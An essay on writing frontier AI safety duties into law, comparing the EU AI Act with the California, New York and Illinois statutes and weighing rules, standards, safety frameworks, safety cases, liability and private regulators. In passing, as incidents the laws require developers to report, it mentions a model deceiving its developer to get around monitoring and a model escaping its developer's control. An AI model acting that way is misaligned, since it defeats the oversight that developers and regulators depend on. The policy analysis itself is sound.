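# Writing AI safety measures into law: choosing them in advance, checking them from outside, and lobbying over the text

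## What the law can require of an AI developer

AI safety legislation requires companies that build artificial intelligence to guard against serious harm from it. Nearly all of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law since then, and members of Congress have drafted a federal one. The American laws focus on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and on extreme outcomes: a model that helps someone with a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

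Any step that aims to make such harm less likely or less severe is a countermeasure. A mandate is a legal duty to take a countermeasure, with a penalty for a company that does not. Three countermeasures are familiar from the large AI companies:

- Capability tests before release. The developer checks whether a new model could, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen, or break into a computer network unaided.
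- Protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever copies them has the model, without the safeguards the developer built around it, so developers restrict who can reach the files.
- Incident reporting. When something goes badly wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model that deceives the people monitoring it, the developer tells an authority.

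Developers can take any of these measures without a law requiring it. In its 2025 statute, California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which are plans for finding and handling severe risks from their models, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces these findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A mandate matters for companies that would otherwise skip a measure or stop taking it.

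### Five forms of duty

A legislator who wants a countermeasure taken can write the duty in five ways.

- A prescriptive requirement names the measure: every developer must put a specified set of biological-weapons questions to each new model and file the scores.
- A performance requirement fixes a measurable result and leaves the means open: a model must refuse 99.9% of requests for help with nerve agents in a government test, however the developer achieves that.
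- A management requirement obliges the developer to make a risk plan, follow it and show that it did: the developer decides which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without safeguards, writes that down, and then has to act on it.
- A disclosure requirement obliges the developer to hand over information: it must publish a summary of its test results on the day it releases a model.
- Liability makes the developer pay after the harm: the victims of a cyberattack can sue a developer that released the attacking model without reasonable precautions.

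Liability differs from the other forms of duty because the legislature does not have to specify any countermeasure in advance. A court decides afterwards what the developer should have done. A legislature can also reduce liability for developers that accept other duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report.

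Real statutes mix the forms, and their titles are a poor guide to which ones they use. It helps to read the penalty clause to see what a company has to do wrong before it must pay.

### What four laws require, and from when

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. All of them must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under the timetable the EU adopted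 in 2024, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine began a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. These rules mostly govern how developers manage risk, but they also require a good deal of disclosure, much of it to regulators rather than the public.

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including dangerous-capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of weights. Each new model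 needs a transparency report. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fine, up to $1 million per violation, also applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". That clause makes SB 53 a management requirement with disclosure attached. The statute sets no test and no level of safety. Read literally, it requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company with a thin approach might well comply if it described that approach honestly and followed it.

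New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on December 19, 2025. A March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law, according to *The new frontier*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its requirements take the same forms as California's, management and disclosure, but several details are stricter. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of their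 ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and together pay that office's costs.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file an ownership statement from January 1, 2027, and to have a safety framework and a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports. If that duty begins with the Act itself in 2027, a large developer will have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework it does not yet need to have. The audit is the most prescriptive duty in the three state laws, because the Act specifies the measure and limits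 who may carry it out. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires one. However, the auditor examines whether the developer met the Act's framework and disclosure duties, so even this requirement is mainly about how the developer manages risk.

| Law | Duties apply from | Serious incidents | Highest fine | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
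| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (fines a year later) | without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | management, then disclosure |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | management and disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | management and disclosure |
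| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (ownership statement); January 1, 2028 (framework, audit) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | management and disclosure, with a prescriptive audit |

The last column has a gap for performance because none of the four laws limits how dangerous a model may be. New York came closest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank writing at the time, the version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that pose certain risks. The amended Act contains no such bar. The laws also mostly leave out liability. The three state laws leave existing legal remedies unchanged, and the New York and Illinois acts state that they create no new right for private parties to sue.

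In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey makes a respectable case for this pattern. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. California may already be moving beyond this approach. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The baseline standards would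 be prescriptive or performance requirements, depending on how the drafters write them.

### Three difficulties for the drafter

The drafter of an AI safety law has to choose safety measures before anyone knows which ones work. Frontier models are new, the worst harms have not happened, and a test that was informative for last year's model may reveal little about this year's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and government bodies check their claims. That is a sensible use of a first law, though it means the law may not reduce the risk very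 much by itself.

It can also be hard for anyone outside the company to tell whether it complied. Among the incidents SB 53 requires developers to report is a model using deception against its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the developer is in a position to notice this, and outsiders can't distinguish a developer that stays silent from one with nothing to report. Published frameworks are easier to inspect, but companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even whether the law covers a developer depends on a compute figure in the developer's own records. California's legislature evidently saw this last problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, aiming for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier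 developer".

AI developers also help shape the text of these laws. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would write the state laws into federal statute and then preempt (override) them. The blueprint appeared in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state framework as the basis for a national standard. It adds that advocates had also pushed for an audit duty in California and New York, but neither final law included one.

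Some of this influence is legitimate. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and a legislature that refused to hear them would write worse law. But few people understand the subject, and they move between jobs in the field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they do mean that a drafter looking for disinterested technical advice will have few people to ask.

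Easing one of these difficulties can make another worse. A drafter who worries most about checking may choose duties that anyone can verify but that do little for safety. SB 53, for example, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with seven items about a new model, including the company's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. A journalist could quickly check most of these, but none of them makes a catastrophe less likely. The items that do bear on catastrophe are summaries of large developers' own risk assessments, and a reader cannot tell from a summary whether the assessment was any good.

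A drafter who worries most about what is not yet known may leave the wording loose so that better methods can fit under it later. Loose wording is also the easiest for a company's lobbyists to defend in the legislature, because flexibility is hard to oppose, and the easiest for its lawyers to use in court. Even accidental looseness can help a company. The New York and Illinois statutes both define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but neither defines "large frontier model", the term they use when penalizing anyone who operates one without filing the ownership statement. A judge would probably read the term sensibly, but a defendant could still dispute its meaning.

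### The testing clause

Here is a mandate that a legislator might write on a first attempt:

> Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities and apply adequate safeguards.

The first half of the testing clause looks prescriptive because it names testing as the measure, while the second half looks like a performance requirement without a measurable result. Most voters would support the clause, and a developer's lawyers could easily accept it because it leaves undecided almost everything a court would need to know.

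- Which models? A broad line burdens relatively benign models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, and a narrow one can miss dangerous ones. "New" is slippery as well. SB 53 also covers a "substantially modified" version of an old model, but leaves the large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.
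- Which tests? A developer could ask its model ten chemistry questions, record the answers and stop. The clause does not name the dangerous capabilities, or fix how hard the testers must try to bring them out.
- What counts as adequate? Safeguards that defeat a curious teenager may do nothing against a trained biologist. The state laws do define the harm they have in mind, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They do not fix how small the chance of it must be before a developer may release.
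- Who judges? Under the clause as it stands, the developer does. If anyone else ever gets a say, it will be a court, after the release and quite possibly after the harm.

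## How much to fix in the statute and how much to leave open

The testing clause names no test and sets no level of safety. The drafter could specify both in the statute. Otherwise, a regulator, a court, an auditor or the developer itself will have to do so after the clause becomes law. Legislatures faced this choice long before AI, in laws on speed limits, meat and chemical plants, and the research on those cases gives a drafter some usable criteria for making it.

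### What rules and standards cost

"Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while whoever judges the act decides afterwards what a standard required. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard takes more effort to use, because each driver has to decide what "reasonable" means in the conditions that night, and then a judge has to decide it again.

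Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 1 to write and 1 per use. After ten uses, each has cost 11. After a hundred, the rule has cost 20 and the standard 101. This is why a law that applies to millions of drivers should usually give a number.

Now suppose that the law applies once a month, each time a developer releases a frontier model, and that the rule is out of date after six months. By then the rule has cost 10.6 and the standard 7. The rule would have to stay useful for ten months just to break even. If the legislature replaced it every six months, the bill for a year would be 21.2, against 13 for the standard. Heavier use would reverse the result: at five uses a month, the rule costs 13 over its six months and the standard 31. So the drafter needs two estimates, how often people will apply the provision and how long its content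 will stay right. Frontier AI probably scores low on both, with few developers and tests that age quickly. (A developer's lawyers may consult the provision many times for each release, though, so the number of releases understates its use.)

These sums leave out the law's effect on behavior. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it says. A developer that has to guess what "adequate safeguards" means may do too little, or may waste money on safeguards that nobody would have asked for. An outdated rule also stays in force, though the sums treat it as if it disappeared, so a developer can comply fully by running a test that no longer reveals anything. Standards are a problem for extreme harms because, if a court decides what the standard requires, its first ruling may come after people have died. A regulator could apply the standard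 before release instead, but it would need to know which safeguards are adequate.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, and drafters easily confuse the two. A ban on releasing any model that scores above 20% on a named test is a simple rule, and a forty-page testing protocol is a complex one. "No unreasonable risk" is a simple standard, and an instruction to weigh eight listed factors is a complex one. Adding words to the testing clause therefore does not make it a rule. The ten framework topics in California's SB 53, for example, add detail without specifying how much safety is enough.

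### Whether anyone can measure results, and whether firms are alike

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by when it intervenes in a company's work. Management requirements intervene when the company plans, prescriptive requirements (which they call "technology-based") when it acts, and performance requirements when the results appear. To choose among the three, they first ask whether the government can measure the results it cares about, or something closely correlated with them, at a reasonable cost. They also ask whether the regulated companies operate in similar ways and use technology that stays stable over time.

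| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can measure results** | prescriptive or performance requirement | performance requirement |
| **Government cannot measure results** | prescriptive requirement | management requirement |

Frontier AI law is meant to prevent catastrophes, but in most years careful and reckless developers alike would cause none. Test scores are the obvious measurable proxy, but nobody has shown how closely they track the danger.

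On the second question, frontier developers look fairly similar at any given moment, because there are only a few of them and they all train large neural networks. But their technology is far from stable. Even at one moment, a single test may not suit every model. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the best way to draw out what a model can do sometimes differs significantly between models. That puts pre-release testing in the bottom right cell, where Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management requirements.

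Other duties fall in other cells. A regulator can easily see whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. Protecting a model's weights resembles other computer security, where companies already share many practices. The test applies to each duty separately, so a statute that uses one form for all of them will get some wrong.

Coglianese and Lazer's best example of a management requirement comes from meat processing. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which did little to detect microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they do when something exceeds the limit. Companies do not need advance approval for their plans, but a bad plan can put them in violation. A safety framework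 for AI is based on much the same idea.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, identifies a weakness in the comparison. She argues that letting private companies decide how much risk is acceptable is not a great problem in food safety, where the risks are well understood, but is a massive one for a new technology that could affect almost every economic activity. A meat processor setting a limit for bacteria can draw on a century of microbiology, while an AI developer setting a limit for its model's help with bioweapons has no comparable body of knowledge. So frontier AI may fall in the management cell mainly because the other cells fit it even worse.

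### When a company will make a serious plan

A duty to plan does nothing if companies write plans that cost them nothing. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two steps. The company first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cp*. It does not yet know *M*, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan, so it uses the expected value *E(M)*. It then learns *M* and decides whether to carry out the plan. The law can add an expected penalty *P1* for not planning and another, *P2*, for planning but not following the plan.

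Without a law, a company plans if *E(M)* − *Cp* is positive and follows the plan if *M* is positive, which gives four cases.

- Planning pays and so does following the plan. No mandate is necessary.
- Planning does not look worthwhile, but following the plan would pay. A duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, and leaves them free to ignore the result. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.
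- Planning pays, but following the plan does not. The law has to enforce the plan.
- Neither pays. The law has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common case, and put food safety in it, partly because investigators can rarely trace an illness back to one plant.

Frontier developers probably sit somewhere between the last two cases. Several wrote safety frameworks before any law required one, so they must have seen some benefit in planning. Following the framework becomes expensive later, when it says to hold back a finished model. A company will do so if the penalty for ignoring the framework is larger than the loss from holding the model back, that is, if *M* > −*P2*. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $50 million, an invented figure, and the fine for ignoring the framework is $1 million, the most SB 53 allows per violation. Ignoring the framework is cheaper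 even if the developer is certain to pay the fine. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits may make up the difference, but the statute does not control those.

Enforcing plans can also discourage companies from making them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain from planning, *E(M)*, is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the company to take at a cost of $2 million. *E(M)* falls to −$100,000, and the company prefers not to plan. An AI developer in the same position can leave an awkward capability out of its tests, or set the threshold for safeguards so high that no model will reach it for years.

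A law that enforces a company's promises therefore has to specify, at least partly, which promises the company must make, and somebody in government has to be able to judge them. Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to write plans that minimize their own costs if the regulator can't evaluate the planning. A 2002 report by Congress's audit office found that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors mostly lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate companies' plans, even though they were present in every plant.

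Laws that require a plan differ in how much they specify about it. The Massachusetts regulations require only a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, while the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents require written instructions for eight situations, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Vague criteria make enforcement arbitrary and make it easier for an inspector who has come to side with the industry to favor it. Very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified a management requirement.

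The legislature can also combine planning requirements with numerical limits, as the Department of Agriculture did when it added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules. The limits were not enough on their own, because inspectors test only samples and some meat ships before the results come back. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's legal authority, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A drafter who expects a regulator to add numerical limits later should explicitly give it that power.

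### Who should fill in the detail

Schuett and colleagues turn these considerations into a procedure for frontier AI. Drafters first set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. The requirement can be more detailed if experts understand the risk well, if it is clear which behavior would reduce it, if legal certainty matters a great deal, and if companies would interpret a loose duty in their own favor.

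The drafter then decides who should supply the detail: the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need changing and how slowly each body moves, whose interests match the law's purpose, and whether the bodies that delegate can supervise the ones they delegate to. Legislatures are usually the slowest to make updates, but standards bodies can also be slow when many parties must agree. Even voluntary standards can have legal effect. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law, so if industry dominates that body, it in effect writes much of the law.

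The procedure gives different answers for different duties. Schuett and colleagues apply it to nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities | abstract | developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Model evaluations and attack testing | abstract, even in voluntary standards | developers |
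| Reporting information about models | quite specific | regulators |
| Security, including model weights | in between | regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in the AI itself | regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for AI |
| Labels on AI-generated material | rather specific | standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
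| Research on AI risks | abstract, though rules on access for outside researchers could be firmer | government institutes for priorities; companies, academia and civil society for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | quite abstract | standards bodies for objectives, developers for methods |
| Checks on training data | quite abstract | developers, under high-level principles |

The specific entries mostly concern information or borrow from older fields. Governments know roughly what they want to ask about a model, and software companies have run programs for reporting flaws for years. Nearly all the entries that would directly stop a dangerous release are abstract, including both halves of the testing clause. The half on evaluations is abstract mainly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities through better prompts, extra tools or further training.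 Elicitation can change the measured result a great deal, and a developer's own staff know best which techniques work on their model. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues would let a standards body set a performance requirement, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but not the technique for meeting it.

Overall, Schuett and colleagues advise starting with broad principles, such as keeping risks to "an acceptable level", and moving toward rules as good practice emerges. Their advice depends on oversight by regulators, who need access to information, powers to investigate and the ability to correct a company that does too little. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent outsiders should test models too, and governments should urgently build expertise. A legislature could easily enact only the broad principle,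 which costs companies least, and leave out the oversight.

Schuett and colleagues also base their advice on seven assumptions: that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

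The assumption about judging looks the weakest. Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it, but a regulator that can't say what a good test for bioweapons risk looks like may not recognize a bad one, especially when the company that designed the test is explaining why it is good. The assumption about developers' interests is also awkward, because it supports both broad principles and precise rules. A company that can't be trusted with a broad principle may also game a precise rule, and Schuett and colleagues say they do not know which concern should take priority.

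American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules to more flexible ones. The change began in the 1990s, after the detailed rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. However, the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, and AI regulators don't start with that advantage.

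### Published safety frameworks

If a statute leaves the measure open, somebody still has to anticipate which capabilities will be dangerous and what will contain them. The three state laws give most of that task to the developer, through the safety framework. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others defends this "trust but verify" approach. Its advantage over a prescriptive law is that the legislature does not have to guess right the first time, because what the companies write will inform the next law.

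The objection is that a company sets its own standards and then judges whether it has met them. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so firm promises create a legal risk that vague ones avoid, and lawyers will notice this over time. For example, a developer that commits to holding back any model that passes a named threshold takes on more risk than one that commits to "consider appropriate mitigations". Hadfield's complaint about who decides acceptable risk also applies, because under such a law the company decides, though the public can read its decision.

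Publication helps somewhat. The Massachusetts plans were confidential, so neighbors could not complain about a weak one, whereas journalists, rival companies and legislators can compare AI frameworks, except for the parts companies redact. Comparison is most useful when at least one developer sets a high standard. If they all set low ones, a weak framework won't stand out. The Carnegie report says that SB 53 should not be the end of the process, and treats the required level of detail as one of the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

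A legislature could also require companies to disclose information only to the government. Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national registry in 2023. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, its training data, the tests they ran and what they knew of its capabilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Companies have less reason to be vague in a confidential filing, but outsiders could no longer compare the filings, so oversight would depend on how well the registry's staff could assess them.

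### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and backs the argument with evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older design rules said that companies could follow all of them without examining whether the whole system was safe. The reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

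A safety case covers one system, but in it the developer also has to defend the safety framework that covers the whole company. The developer has to explain why a model below the company's own bioweapons threshold is safe to release, not just show that its model scored below that threshold. A company that had set a conveniently high threshold would find this hard to do.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, breaks that claim into a set of capability limits, and offers evidence that the model stays below each one. The evidence consists of expert consultation on where the limits should lie, test results, and a report from outside attackers.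 The developer also allows a margin for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and has to prepare a new case once improvement exceeds that margin.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the sketch would be sufficient, but it shows how much depends on the argument. A developer could not establish a one-in-ten-million chance by counting accidents, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without one. The figure can only come from reasoning about what the model can do and who would use it.

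Safety cases, like frameworks, leave it to the developer to foresee what safety will require, but the developer does this later, when the model exists and someone can test it. That makes the task easier, and the law stays current because each case uses the methods available at the time. The legislature still has to define "safe enough" or name someone who will.

Critics in other industries say that safety cases create false assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. They also warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. That warning matters more now that models, according to the Carnegie report, have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The developer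 of such a model can't rely on the simplest argument, that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. It has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both claims are harder to support.

### Liability and insurance

Liability, at least under a negligence test, is the purest form of what Kaplow calls a standard. The developer has to do the forecasting and, unlike an official, loses money if its forecast is wrong.

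Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion plans a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion in damage (all figures invented). The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. If a safeguard would remove the risk for $50 million, society should want it, but the developer would rationally skip it. The most valuable AI companies could pay much more than $20 billion, but a severe engineered pandemic would probably bankrupt any of them.

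Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the developer has to carry $100 billion of cover, its insurer can expect to pay out $100 million on average for each such release and could offer a discount of up to that amount for the safeguard, so the $50 million safeguard pays for itself. The insurer becomes a kind of private inspector. The Environmental Protection Agency has tried this approach, using insurers' loss-prevention engineers to check chemical plants. But this depends on the insurer knowing that the chance is one in a thousand and that the safeguard works. Insurers usually learn such things from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They might refuse cover or charge every developer the same, and either way the careful developer would gain nothing.

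Liability is also hard to prove. Food companies underinvest in safety partly because nobody can trace the illness to them, and the victims of a biological attack would have to show that a model helped the attacker, and which model. Coglianese and Lazer mention liability only in passing, as a tool that is sometimes inadequate by itself, which seems right for extreme AI risks. Liability is still a useful backstop for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and a legislature should be wary of giving it up in exchange for a published plan, as the Illinois bill of February 2026 proposed.

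### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose to hand the technical work to a new industry of private regulators. Under their plan, the government sets outcomes. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model does not raise the risk of a terrorist attack above what existing tools without AI allow. Private firms then compete for licenses to turn such outcomes into tests and procedures. Every developer has to sign up with one of these firms and follow its requirements, and the government treats a developer in good standing with its private regulator as in good standing with the government too. The government watches the private regulators and suspends or removes the license of any whose methods fail to deliver the outcome.

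The proposal addresses two gaps that Hadfield sees in current AI law. Elected governments have left companies to choose the level of risk, and nobody has the science to tell companies how to reach a given level. Under the proposal, officials would set the level of risk, and competition would attract investment to pay for the missing science. The job of looking ahead would pass to specialists who are paid to do it and who, unlike the developers, do not profit from releasing the model.

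The nearest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, has to approve its rules. Unlike the regulators in the plan, FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it by outcomes. Hadfield acknowledges that some critics think FINRA has come to behave like a government agency and lost the benefits of being private. FINRA therefore shows that a state can supervise a private regulator, but it has not tested competition between private regulators.

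Competition also gives critics reason to worry, since developers would choose their own regulator and the most lenient one might win the most customers. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Hadfield replies that a lax private regulator could lose its license and with it all its business, and that public regulators face pressures of their own, such as campaign money and officials' hopes of a job in industry. She thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may be less likely.

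Her reply works if the government can tell that a private regulator is failing. For hiring software or self-driving cars, it could count biased decisions or crashes. For bioweapons, it would see years without an attack whether the regulator was good or bad, which is the same measurement problem that put frontier AI in the management cell. Hadfield says the model rests entirely on the government's capacity to oversee the private regulators. She expects that to be easier than regulating developers directly, in part because there would be fewer private regulators than companies. At the frontier there might not be many fewer. With half a dozen developers and three regulators, each regulator would have about two customers, and a developer could put half its regulator's income at risk by threatening to leave. The plan looks more promising for the much larger number of companies that build products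 on AI models.

### The testing clause in three forms

Here is the testing clause as a rule:

> Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must test it on the 500 biology and cybersecurity questions in Schedule 1. If the model answers more than 100 correctly, the developer may release it only with safeguards that block at least 99% of the requests in Schedule 2.

As a standard:

> A developer must not release a new frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

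And as a management requirement:

> Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a safety framework. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the framework must state which tests the developer will run, which results call for safeguards, which safeguards it will then apply, and why these steps keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low. The developer must run those tests, apply those safeguards, and keep records that show it did.

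| | Rule | Standard | Management requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the detail | the legislature, in advance | a regulator or court, case by case | the developer, before release |
| What an outsider can check | the scores | little, until something goes wrong | whether the developer kept to its framework |
| How it goes out of date | the questions stop revealing danger | hardly at all | the developer stops improving its framework |
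| Cheapest way to comply without reducing risk | train the model to do well on Schedule 2 and nothing else | argue later that the risk looked reasonable | set thresholds that no model will reach |

The rule is the only version that a developer's lawyer could apply quickly, but it is also the only one that a legislature could get badly wrong. If a threshold of 100 correct answers is too lenient, the statute will have approved dangerous models, and their developers will claim in court that they followed the law. The standard can't fail in that way, but it gives cautious developers almost no guidance and leaves reckless ones room to argue that they complied. It would suit a country with an expert regulator that reviews each model before release.

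The management version is the better starting point for a legislature without such a regulator. Its most useful words are "and why", an idea taken from the safety case. They require a developer with a high threshold to defend it in public, and they give a regulator something specific to reject, if the statute grants that power. Naming the three dangers adds a small rule to the management requirement, so that a developer can't leave out one it would rather not examine. But the developer still chooses the tests, and the clause doesn't stop it from choosing ones that its model will pass.

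## Choosing a countermeasure before it is known what works

Drafters could name tests and safeguards in the law to stop developers from picking tests that their models will pass. They would then be choosing countermeasures before anyone has seen them prevent a catastrophe. Whether this is wise depends on how well experts can tell useful measures from useless ones, and on how much damage a wrong choice would do.

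### What experts agree on

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and weapons of mass destruction. Eight measures stood out in both the ratings and the experts' preferred combinations.

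| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, from the lowest of the four risks to the highest |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Board risk committees, chief risk officers and similar governance | 59–79% |
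| Limits, set by a third party, that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |

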